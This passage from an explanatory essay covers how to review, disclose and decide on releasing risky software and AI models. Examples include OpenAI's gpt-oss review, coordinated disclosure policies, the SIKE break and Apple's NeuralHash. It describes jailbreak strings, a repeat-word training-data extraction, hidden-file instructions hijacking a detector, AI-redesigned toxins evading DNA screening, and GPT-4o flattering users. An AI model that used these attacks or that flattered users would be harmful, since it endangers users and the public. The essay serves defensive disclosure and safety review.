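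OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations and published its reasons.

- The experts wanted the model to make several attempts at each step and choose the best one in every test. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from the rest. The results that it published for hacking support this, since none of the extra methods added more than four points.
- They wanted the company to stop using ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, when judging whether a model was High, because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that no other test gave the same information.
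- They suggested measuring how far an open model could fill in for a closed one whenever the closed one refused to help. OpenAI expected to learn little from this, because most of its tests use harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous ones, and closed models rarely refuse those.

The dispute over ProtocolQA mattered because o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, as METR (2025) noted. Without it, OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that o3 was a safe yardstick. The new test made that argument less dependent on ProtocolQA, because o3 fell short of the experts on the new test too. The third refusal is less reassuring, because if closed models answer the test questions because the questions are harmless, the tests are only indirect evidence about real attacks.

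METR made 17 of the recommendations and was satisfied with most of the response, but it could not find out what threshold OpenAI uses for High. OpenAI said it had set its biology thresholds in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. A reader can therefore check that gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most tests, but has to take OpenAI's word that o3 is safe enough. Companies have still not agreed on such a threshold, and in November 2026 Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

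The terms also limited the review. OpenAI considered only proposals that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR did not examine whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval to publish. METR says it removed a reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but that its conclusions did not change. OpenAI said it had adopted nine of METR's recommendations, while METR's table lists eight. With a shared log, readers could have seen which one they disagreed about.

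### Evidence after the release

OpenAI had removed some dangerous biology from the model's training data to make it less useful to attackers. The model was still about as good at biology as o4-mini, which had been trained on more of that material. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) contrast this result with other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology, and suspect that the details of the filter matter. In OpenAI's model, the one safeguard that strangers could not simply train away had made little measurable difference, and the case for release rested almost entirely on the model not being capable enough to be dangerous.

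The same paper reports that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update had made GPT-4o, a model OpenAI hosts, flatter its users and encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which it cannot do for the copies of gpt-oss that people have downloaded.

On the day of the release, OpenAI also opened a contest with $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in the smaller model, Infosecurity Magazine reported. More than 5,900 people took part, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), and one of the leading entries described ways around the safeguards of models that reason before they answer. The contest could help OpenAI with later models, but it came too late for this one. If OpenAI had held it on a hosted version during the three-week delay, it could have acted on the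 results before the release.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their worst case may not be the worst possible. Their training sets were small and their tools simple, and an attacker might gain more by teaching the model the material that OpenAI had removed. Attackers also have more time than OpenAI had. The weights will stay as they were in August 2025, while methods of retraining them improve. The tests are good evidence of what a well-funded attacker could have done with gpt-oss that summer, but weaker evidence of what one could do in 2028.

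Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic warned that it might soon be difficult or impossible to rule out the next level of danger in its models. A developer who waits for proof of safety will therefore never finish her review, and running out of money is little evidence that she has reviewed enough. She can better judge when to stop by estimating what the reviewers have missed.

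### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and seeing how many of the next catch have a mark. The same method works for flaws. Suppose two teams examine the same version of the reporting tool without talking to each other. Team A finds 12 flaws and team B finds 10, with six on both lists. B has found half of A's 12 flaws, so it probably finds about half of all flaws. Its 10 would then be half the total:

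estimated total = A's flaws × B's flaws / flaws in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams know of 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 flaws, so about four are still undiscovered.

This figure is rough. It would be 24 with five flaws in common and 17 with seven, so counting a forged e-mail and a forged calendar invitation as one flaw instead of two can change it a lot. A person outside both teams should match the lists, preferably without knowing what answer the developer would like.

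The estimate is also likely to be too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both teams find the easy ones. Suppose the tool has 32 flaws. Each team has an 80% chance of finding each of the eight easy ones and a 20% chance of finding each of the 24 hard ones. On average, each team will find about 11 flaws, and they will have about six in common, which is almost exactly what A and B reported. The formula would again give an estimate of about four flaws left, when there were really about 16. A third team would do little to show which number was right, since it would find about two new flaws if four remained and about three if 16 did.

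The estimate leaves out flaws that neither team can find. If both teams consist of security researchers, for example, both may fail to notice that the police can't lawfully read the transcripts. But if one team were all lawyers and the other all hackers, they would have few findings in common, and the formula would produce a total that is far too high. For the method to work, both teams need a similar mix of people.

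A high estimate of the remaining flaws is a good reason to continue the review, but a low one is only a weak reason to stop, especially since the formula treats all flaws alike. The four that remain might be spelling mistakes in the appeal form, or one of them might let a stalker read his victim's reports.

### How much a clean test is worth

For some faults, the developer mainly needs to know how often they happen. Suppose she runs the reporting tool on 30,000 innocent sessions and it makes no false report. If it wrongly flagged one innocent session in 10,000, the chance of such a clean run would be

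(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 5%

A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. As a shortcut, statisticians calculate this limit by dividing three by the number of trials.

That is a tenth of the rate in the first version of the tool, but it could still mean about 1,000 false reports against 90 true ones. She would need about 333,000 innocent sessions without a mistake to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 111,000, the point at which half the reports are true. If there had been one mistake in the original 30,000, she could show only that the rate is below about 1 in 6,300.

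The calculation assumes that the sessions are independent. If 300 volunteers supply 100 sessions each, the 100 from one volunteer may all be similar, such as those of a novelist researching a poisoning. In the worst case, the test provides little more information than 300 independent trials, and the developer can rule out only rates above 1%.

The result also applies only to sessions like those she tested. If one session in 1,000 comes from a toxicology laboratory, the 30,000 include about 30 of them, and even after a clean run the tool could still make false reports on nearly 10% of such sessions. The figure doesn't measure the risk of forgery, because an attacker looks for a session that will fool the tool instead of picking one at random.

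She should also decide on the number of sessions before she starts, and keep those sessions separate from the ones she uses to adjust the detector. If she tunes the detector until 30,000 particular sessions pass, she has shown only that it handles those sessions. If she changes the detector later, she has to start the count again.

### SIKE

Developers often argue that their system is safe because nobody has broken it. Few had as much reason to say this as the designers of SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. They meant it to resist attacks by future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

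David Jao and Luca De Feo published the idea behind SIKE in 2011, and a larger team entered SIKE in a contest for new encryption standards in November 2017. NIST, which had chosen the Advanced Encryption Standard, ran the contest, and anyone could study the entries. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a deliberately weakened version of SIKE. In 2021 Craig Costello, one of the designers, argued in SIKE's favour that the problem it rested on had withstood a decade of study. On 5 July 2022 NIST selected its first four winners and moved SIKE and three other candidates into a fourth and final round.

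On 30 July, 25 days later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack. Their program, running on one core of an ordinary processor, broke the weakest official version of SIKE in about 62 minutes and the strongest in less than 21 hours. It broke the version with the $50,000 prize in about six minutes. Other researchers soon made the attack faster, and SIKE's designers accepted that nobody should use it.

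The attack exploited extra information that the two computers had to send each other for the method to work. Cryptographers had been suspicious of this information for years, and in 2017 Christophe Petit used it to break some variants, though not SIKE itself. Castryck and Decru combined this information with a geometry theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the method. The earlier reviewers had plenty of time, but apparently none of them connected the theorem with the problem.

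The 11 years without a break proved little. If a break had been equally likely every year, then by the rule for clean tests, those years would exclude only rates above about 3/11, or 27% a year. The evidence is weaker still because SIKE attracted much less attention at the beginning than in its later years.

The contest worked, because NIST had not yet made SIKE a standard, although the break came uncomfortably close to the end. The developer of the reporting tool will have far less than 11 years. When she says that nobody has broken it, she should add who tried, for how long and with what access, so that readers can judge the claim.

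### Whether to pay for another round

Even a clean review leaves some chance of a serious flaw. In the worked example, the chance of a serious flaw is 20% before review, and reviewers miss such a flaw 30% of the time. They correctly find nothing in 80% of cases and miss a flaw in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The chance of a flaw after a clean review is therefore 0.06 / 0.86, or about 7%.

A second review of the same quality would prevent about 0.07 × 0.7 × (40 − 1) = 1.9 units of expected loss. The delay would again lose 1 unit, so the developer should get the second review. If it is also clean, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. A third review would then prevent only about 0.6 units, less than the delay would lose, so she should stop after two.

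This assumes that the second group is as likely as the first to catch any remaining flaws. If its members are similar to the first group's, it will probably miss many of the same ones. The second review is worthwhile only if it would catch more than about 37% of the serious flaws the first missed. For an overlap estimate, the developer needs two similar teams working on the same version, but for a new round she should look for people the first group would not have thought to ask. For SIKE, those people might have been geometers.

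## Telling others whose systems share the flaw

Reviewers will sometimes find a flaw that is also present in products people already use. Suppose a reviewer shows that someone could frame an innocent user by leaving a forged file in a shared folder, and the developer knows that another company already sells a similar tool to 40 banks. She can fix her own design in an afternoon, but that won't protect the banks' employees. If she publishes the finding immediately, anyone who wants to frame one of them will know how.

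Security researchers regularly face this problem, and most handle it through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they warn those who can fix the flaw before telling the public.

### From private report to public notice

The developer starts by finding the company's address for security reports, which many companies publish on their websites. She writes privately to explain what is wrong, which version she tested, how to reproduce the fault, whom it could hurt and when she intends to publish. She should test only a copy she has permission to attack, because framing a real bank clerk to demonstrate the fault could be a crime.

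The company acknowledges the report, which means only that someone there has read it. It then tries to reproduce the fault and works out which versions have it. It has to check because the developer saw the product only from outside and may have misunderstood what happened.

Next, the company writes a repair and ideally lets her test it, because a first repair can be incomplete or create a new weakness. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, recalls several such cases in its disclosure policy. Once customers can install the repair, or the deadline has passed, the company or the developer publishes a notice that names the product, explains the danger and tells users what to do.

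If the company doesn't answer, she can ask a coordinator to pass on her report. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which companies find harder to ignore than a stranger.

When several companies share a flaw, they should all learn of it at about the same time, because the first to publish a repair reveals the flaw in the others' products. But every extra recipient may leak the report. If each has a 3% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 14% with five recipients and 46% with 20. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with other affected organisations. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks, slower repairs and inconsistent decisions about whom to include.

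### How long to wait

A hacker who called himself Rain Forest Puppy wrote an early policy, the RFPolicy, in 2000. It gives the maker of a product five working days to reply to the person who found the flaw. A maker who replies and gives good reasons can have more time for the repair, so the five days are not comparable with the longer repair deadlines in later policies.

| Policy | What the maker must do | Time from the report | What happens otherwise |
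|---|---|---|---|
| RFPolicy | Reply to the finder | 5 working days | The finder publishes |
| CERT/CC | Repair the flaw | 45 days | CERT/CC publishes anyway, except in unusual cases |
| Google Project Zero | Repair the flaw | 90 days, or up to 104 if the maker commits to a date | The team publishes the details |
| Google Project Zero, if attackers are already using the flaw | Repair the flaw | 7 days | The team publishes the details |

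If the maker repairs a flaw within the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waits 30 days after the repair before making the flaw public, so that users can install the repair. If the team reports a flaw on 1 March and the maker repairs it on 30 April, the flaw becomes public on 30 May, the same day it would have without a repair.

For more than a decade before Project Zero existed, Google's researchers let makers choose the publication date. Many repairs took over six months, and some never came. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers repaired 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. Project Zero published the other 60 without a repair. It has rarely extended a deadline further. The longest extension gave makers a total of 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in processors from several manufacturers.

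Judging by those figures, makers can usually meet a 90-day deadline when Google sends the report. An unknown developer may get less attention. Google Project Zero says some companies have handled its reports at the expense of reports that came without a deadline, so she has good reason to set one.

In July 2025 the team began announcing each report within about a week. The announcement names the product, the company or project responsible for it, and the date the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025), who introduced the change as a trial, wanted repairs to pass more quickly from one company to the next. A chip maker may have repaired its driver while the phone makers that use it haven't yet included the repair in their updates, and those phone makers can't ask about a flaw they don't know about.

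Willis accepted that the announcements would be unwelcome noise for makers whose products nobody else builds on. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) that he had "mixed feelings" about the change. The team continued it anyway, and its public list of 2025 reports (Google Project Zero, 2025) points readers to another list for 2026.

An early announcement is riskier for a small product. An attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that Android's media software has a flaw, because a program of that size always has some. A reporting tool has only a few parts that an outsider can influence, so announcing that it has a serious flaw may be enough for an attacker to find it. The developer could instead announce that she has reported a problem to "a company that sells monitoring software".

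### The argument for publishing at once

Some researchers reject the private stage and favor full disclosure, in which the finder publishes everything as early as possible. Locksmiths had a similar dispute in the 19th century about whether to tell the public which locks were easy to pick.

Supporters of full disclosure point out that attackers may already know about the flaw. Customers who don't know about it can't switch the product off or demand a repair, and a company has little reason to hurry to fix a flaw the public doesn't know about. Those who favour coordination reply that most users can't act on a description of the flaw until a repair exists, while even an attacker with little skill can use it to attack.

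Much of this disagreement is about how likely attackers are to find the flaw themselves and how many users will protect themselves once they know. Suppose 200 companies run a tool with the flaw, and attackers have a 50% chance of discovering it on their own. If the finder says nothing and nobody repairs the tool, 100 companies on average will be open to a known attack. If she publishes everything and 70% of the companies repair the tool or switch it off, the other 60 will be open to it.

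If attackers had a 20% chance of finding the flaw, silence would leave 40 companies open to attack, while publication would still leave 60. Publishing is therefore safer than silence when that chance is higher than the share of systems that stay unprotected after publication.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to reduce that share before attackers learn about the flaw. If 70% of the companies install a repair after a private warning, and half of the rest do so after the public notice, 30 companies remain open to attack. Companies whose attackers already know about the flaw still lose something, because they could have protected themselves weeks earlier.

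Google Project Zero argues in its policy that publishing a few unrepaired flaws barely helps attackers. One of its reports usually covers only one part of an attack, and anyone able to supply the other parts could probably find a different flaw. But Project Zero also says that some attackers wait for flaws that take little extra work to exploit, such as design flaws and logic errors. Most of the reporting tool's faults are of this kind. For example, someone who reads that the tool trusts any file in a shared folder can exploit that without further research.

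### What happened after disclosures

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied whether public disclosure makes companies repair flaws faster. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that collected reports of flaws, they estimated the chance at any given moment that a company yet to release a repair would do so. Disclosure raised this chance nearly two and a half times.

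A company with a 1% chance each day of releasing a repair for a flaw would have repaired 36% of its flaws after 45 days, compared with 68% if the chance were 2.5%. Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded faster to severe flaws, and that makers of open-source software were quicker than makers of closed software. A second set of data gave consistent results.

The effect is hard to isolate, because finders don't choose at random which flaws to publish. If they tend to report the worst ones privately, and companies hurry to repair those, private reporting will look more effective than it is. The Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software data analysis, used data from the same researchers to plot how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unrepaired, and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. A simple plot doesn't account for severity, so it is weak evidence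 against the larger study. The age of the data is a more serious limitation, because many companies now have staff and routines for handling reports, so publicity may make less difference to them.

Attackers respond to publicity too. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare attacks on flaws that finders had published immediately with attacks on flaws that they had first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws began sooner and spread to more of the firms. The effect was stronger when many other flaws were being reported, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when defenders are busy.

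However, the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. In a post for LSE Business Review, the two researchers suggest that publicity leads firms to install countermeasures earlier, and that attackers then move on. They therefore don't conclude that private reporting is better.

Some of the acceleration may come from how the alerts work, since many intrusion alarms detect an attack only after somebody has supplied a description of it, and full disclosure lets that happen earlier. The firms could also afford such alarms, and people without them may have suffered more from the early attacks.

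Both studies suggest that publicity makes companies and attackers act faster. Faster attacks may be worth accepting if repairs reach most users. For copies that nobody will ever repair, publicity would make attacks start sooner without stopping them.

### The flaw in DNA screening

Biologists and computer scientists recently applied the procedure to a flaw in the software that screens DNA orders. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry in autumn 2023 that someone could use open-source AI tools to redesign a toxin so that the software no longer recognised it. *The Paraphrase Project* also lists a technical report, dated 27 October 2023, in which he and his colleague Bruce Wittmann described their first results.

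The researchers then worked privately with the organisations that could repair the fault, including four companies that make DNA to order. heise online's *Study* reports that they used AI to create more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and tested them on four screening systems. Thousands of the variants got through. The team developed repairs and put them into use before publishing the full results.

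The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* described the joint effort in December 2024. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, decides who may see the most sensitive material.

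The repaired systems caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to Donlon, writing for the engineering site GlobalSpec. That figure can't be compared directly with the thousands of earlier misses, because it covers only the variants of greatest concern, while the earlier count includes many that probably would not work. Wittmann and colleagues say detection improved greatly for the variants most likely to keep their original function. The variants were computer predictions, so it is uncertain how many would have been harmful.

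One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that researchers had recognised the problem early. Screening software looks for known proteins of concern, but the expert said it will also need to predict dangerous proteins that nobody has made yet, which is harder.

Microsoft calls the project a "cybersecurity-style response", but it took much longer than most software repairs. Nearly two years passed between the first report and the paper in *Science*, whereas Project Zero's deadline would have made the details public in late January 2024. The longer wait was easier to justify because a successful attack could have done far more harm than most software flaws do. It was also risky, because the design tools were public and somebody else could have had the same idea.

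It also helped that the researchers could identify the organisations that ran the screening software, and that those organisations could update it on their own machines. Nobody could withdraw the open-source design tools, so the team fixed the screening step, which every order has to pass before the DNA is made.

The developer of the reporting tool can tell the police how easily someone can forge a suspicious file, and recommend that they never act on an automated report of one without other evidence. She can't repair strangers' copies of the tool, but this would protect people from every version that carelessly e-mails the police whenever it finds such a file, including versions she has never heard of.

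### When there is nobody to repair the flaw

Delaying a warning until a deadline makes sense if more users will be safe by then. That is usually true of a hosted service, but many copies of published weights or code will never get the repair. Waiting another 90 days may help a few more owners update, but it mostly delays the warning to everyone else.

Even so, it helps owners of old copies to know that they should switch the tool off or put a person between it and the outside world. The developer can publish the name of the faulty version, the danger and a way to reduce it. She should withhold the working forgery, because it would help attackers more than it would help an owner who has already decided to stop using the tool.

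Sometimes the flaw is in an idea that no single company is responsible for, such as letting agents read files from strangers. Any agent that does this may mistake a stranger's instructions for its user's. A finder can warn the largest companies privately, but she will miss the programmer who starts building such an agent next month. Once those companies have had time to respond, publishing a general description of the flaw is the only way to reach that programmer.

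If the flaw exists only in the developer's own unreleased tool, no users need protection. She can publish it at once in her log of findings, where other designers can learn from it.

Before publishing, though, and before correcting the public design, she should check whether products already in use have the same flaw. Google Project Zero treats a public fix to source code as equivalent to disclosure, even when nobody has labeled it a security fix, because attackers study such changes to learn what was wrong. Two versions of a design are even easier to compare. If version 2 says for the first time that files in shared folders don't count as evidence, anyone can guess what version 1 got wrong and try it on the tool the banks use. The developer can correct her private copy immediately and hold back the new public version until the other company has fixed its product or the deadline has passed.

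### Reporting flaws in AI models

Some flaws in AI models can be handled by the ordinary procedure of telling the developer before publishing. In 2023 researchers found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it print parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. OpenAI ran the model on its own machines, so it could change the service for everyone.

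That July, another group had published a flaw that was harder to fix. The group had found strings of characters that made AI models comply with harmful requests. It developed the strings on open-weight models, but some of them also worked on several companies' closed models, and the group warned those companies before publishing. The companies could block those particular strings, but anyone with the method could generate more, and nobody could block them on every copy of the open-weight models.

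Even confirming a flaw is harder with an AI model, because the same request can produce different answers. Suppose that one time in six, a detector follows an instruction hidden in a file. A company that tries the attack three times has a (5/6)³ ≈ 58% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may conclude that the finder was mistaken. With 20 attempts, the chance falls to about 3%. A report on an AI model should therefore state how many times the finder tried the attack, how often it worked, and the exact version and settings.

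In March 2025 Shayne Longpre and more than 30 other researchers proposed a system for such reports. They wanted a standard form, and they wanted AI companies to accept reports about many kinds of flaw and promise not to punish good-faith testers. They also proposed better ways of passing a report to every developer whose model might share the flaw. This would have helped the group with the strings of characters, who had to work out whom to warn, but it would not help with a model whose original developer has lost interest.

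The law has so far focused on incidents. A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. An outsider who discovers that a model could cause such an incident still depends mostly on whatever contact address the company provides to report it.

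AI systems also add to the number of reports about ordinary software. Google has applied the same trial policy of early announcements to flaws found by its AI project Big Sleep, according to Willis. Faster discovery helps only if someone can keep up with the repairs, and Project Glasswing has already left a backlog of unpatched findings. A volunteer who receives 50 accurate reports in a week can't give each one the attention a single report would get.

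### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Until recently, companies decided mostly for themselves how to handle such reports. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, has introduced legal requirements (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect their products' security.

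According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an exploited flaw or a severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days after a repair or other remedy becomes available. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* gives the deadline for the final report on a severe incident as one month after the fuller notification.

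The manufacturer sends all of this through one online platform to a national computer security team, usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main base, and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national team passes the report on to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. The manufacturer also has to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users.

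Suppose the company with 40 banks as customers learns at nine on a Monday morning that someone has framed a clerk with a forged file. If this counts as exploiting a flaw, as it probably does, the company must send its warning by nine on Tuesday and the fuller notification by nine on Thursday. This duty applies even if the company sold the tool years ago, because the rules also cover products already on the market (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026).

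These deadlines are much shorter than Project Zero's because the first report goes to authorities and doesn't have to contain a repair. But collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place is also risky. In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that governments could use the reports for spying, and that thieves would want to steal them. The final text lets a national team delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, so fewer people see it, but other countries are warned later.

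The Act mostly exempts volunteers who give away open-source code without any commercial purpose. Stewards, the Act's term for foundations and other organisations that support open-source projects, will have reporting duties from 11 December 2027, according to Markovic (2026) in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*. Markovic adds that the platform will accept voluntary reports later.

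The reporting duty also doesn't cover flaws that nobody has exploited yet, which are the kind a review before release is most likely to find. These rules don't require a developer who discovers that a forged file can fool another company's tool to tell that company, and the company doesn't have to report the flaw to the authorities until it learns that someone has exploited it.

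## Deciding to release, change or abandon

Once the makers of similar products have been warned, the developer has to decide whether to release her own tool, change it and have it reviewed again, or abandon it. By then she has probably spent months on it and told people it is coming, so she will be tempted to interpret the results favorably. It helps if she has written down, before the review starts, which results will lead to which decision.

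### Criteria for the reporting tool

A useful criterion gives a measurement, a number and a consequence. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying reporting by Bloomberg, describes something similar at Anthropic in February 2025. Shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned that people might use the model to make biological weapons. Anthropic's policy already described two levels of danger. A model at the lower level might give instructions for such a weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. A model at the higher level would significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge. After nearly a week of tests, the staff placed the model at the lower level, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Because the policy already defined the levels, the company did not have to start discussing where to draw the line while its chief executive,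 Dario Amodei, was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion.

The developer of the reporting tool could write criteria like these:

| What she checks | Release the code if | Change it and test again if | Abandon it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | There are none in 333,000 innocent sessions | There are any | After two redesigns, it still reports more than one innocent session in 10,000 |
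| Real misuse, in staged cases | It reports at least 90 out of 100 | It reports fewer | It can catch real cases only by reporting crowds of innocent people |
| Forged evidence | Reviewers get no report in 300 attempts, using at least ten methods | Any forgery works | Every rule that stops forgeries also discards most real evidence |
| The receiving authority | One has agreed in writing to take reports and has handled 20 invented ones | It agreed but couldn't act on some of them | No authority will take them |
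| The worst version a stranger could build | The code saves a hostile builder less than a week | It saves more, in which case she considers offering only a hosted service | Even a hosted service would let customers spy on people |
| Outside review | Two different groups have found no serious flaw in the current version | A serious flaw is still open | Each repair keeps creating new serious flaws |

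The figure of 333,000 sessions follows from how rare real misuse is, but she would have to justify the other numbers. The code must pass every row before she releases it, and a missing result counts as a failure. She shouldn't combine the rows into a single score, because catching poisoners elsewhere doesn't help a clerk who loses his job over a forged file.

Averages can still help her choose between changing the tool and abandoning it. In the worked example, releasing the code is worth 10 − 40p units, where p is the chance of a serious flaw, so a release does more harm than good on average if p is above 25%. Suppose p is 30% and a redesign would subtract 2 units from the tool's value. If the redesign lowered p to 10%, the tool would be worth 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 units. If it lowered p only to 22%, the tool would be worth 10 − 8.8 − 2 = −0.8 units, and she should abandon it. Neither sum includes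 the months she has already spent, because she can't get them back.

### Who decides, and what they write down

Someone other than the developer should be able to block a release. In a company, this could be a safety committee whose members don't lose a bonus if the launch is delayed. A volunteer developer could give this role to one trusted outsider and set up the code repository so that nothing becomes public until both of them approve it.

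Whoever decides should publish their reasons, along with the version they judged, the result for each criterion and any objection they overruled. They should also set a date to review the decision, perhaps three months later, since a rival's release or a better AI model can change it. If that date passes without a decision, the code stays private and the developer explains the delay. If she abandons the tool, she should say why in the public design, or the next person to have the idea may repeat her work and miss the flaw.

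If she finds during the review that one of her criteria was poor, she can change it, but the new criterion should apply only to the next version, and readers should see the old one beside it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes a change that was hard for readers to follow. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it had a model that needed the third. When it released such a model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, its policy no longer contained that promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the system in October 2024 and had still defined the abilities that would call for the fourth level. But the original promise also covered the warning signs that testers would look for, and the company had mentioned the change only in a marked-up PDF, not in its main list of revisions.

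### The unilateralist's curse

One developer's careful decision may not matter much if others can release the same thing. Suppose that ten developers could each release a harmful tool, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

Here p is each developer's chance of making the mistake, and N is the number of developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It can arise even if all ten developers want what is best for everyone and make only honest mistakes, because the most optimistic of them decides for the rest. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-19th century, and it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm to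 introduce them.

One developer's restraint changes little. If she alone decides never to release the tool, the chance that somebody releases it falls from 65% to 61%. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished its first Claude chatbot and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later and the race began anyway, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*.

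Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy. One is for the developers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although this may be impossible if they don't know of each other or if the evidence is itself dangerous. Another is for each developer to discount her own estimate, because if she is about to release something that others have held back, she may have made the largest error. In one version of the mathematical model, a lone developer should act whenever she estimates that a release would do more good than harm. If two developers could act, each should wait until her estimate of the net benefit is 0.54 times the typical size of an error, and if four could, until it equals the typical size of an error.

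The third remedy is to let the group decide even if its members still disagree. They can follow an existing law or custom, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go. If the ten developers vote and a release needs six votes, the chance of a harmful release falls to about one in 7,000, provided they make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty test, they will be wrong together, and the chance is 10% with or without the vote.

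One objection is that deferring to a group will also prevent good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the brave exceptions and forget the harmful ones, and that a vote including the public might have supported him. They concede that more deference could make things worse where custom already discourages independent action.

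The same formula applies to vetoes. If a release needs the consent of all ten developers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they will block a good release 65% of the time. The developer of the reporting tool therefore shouldn't give every reviewer a veto. A single judge with the same error rate would be wrong 10% of the time, whether by blocking a good release or allowing a bad one, and a majority of three independent judges would be wrong about 2.8% of the time.

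Who gets a vote also matters. A vote among programmers who could release a reporting tool would leave out many of the doubters, who never built one because they thought it was a bad idea, and everyone the tool might report. She should at least ask why other capable people haven't released such a tool. They may know of a flaw, or they may just have been busy.

### Apple's system for detecting child-abuse images

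On 5 August 2021 Apple published the design of a system similar to the reporting tool. The system would check photographs that people uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage, against a list of known images of child sexual abuse. A program called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a 96-bit number, or hash. Nearly identical pictures should get the same hash, and different pictures should get different hashes. Once about 30 of a user's photographs matched the list, Apple's staff could decrypt and examine them, and report the user if they confirmed the matches. Apple had asked outside experts to assess the technical design, and published their favourable assessments alongside it.

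Many critics worried more about governments than about the cryptography. A government could order Apple to add pictures of a banned protest to the list, and users couldn't tell, because the list was secret. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University had built a similar system for research and concluded that the technology was dangerous, partly for this reason. More than 90 civil society groups asked Apple to drop the plan. Apple promised to refuse such orders and said it would use only images that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had listed.

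On 18 August a developer announced that he had extracted NeuralHash from iOS 14.3, a version of the iPhone's software, and rebuilt it so that anyone could run it (MacRumors, *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version*, 2021). Apple had released iOS 14.3 the previous December, so the code had been on people's phones for almost eight months before critics saw the design. Within hours, someone else produced a collision, two different images with the same hash. An attacker could use this method to make harmless-looking pictures that matched illegal ones and send them to a victim.

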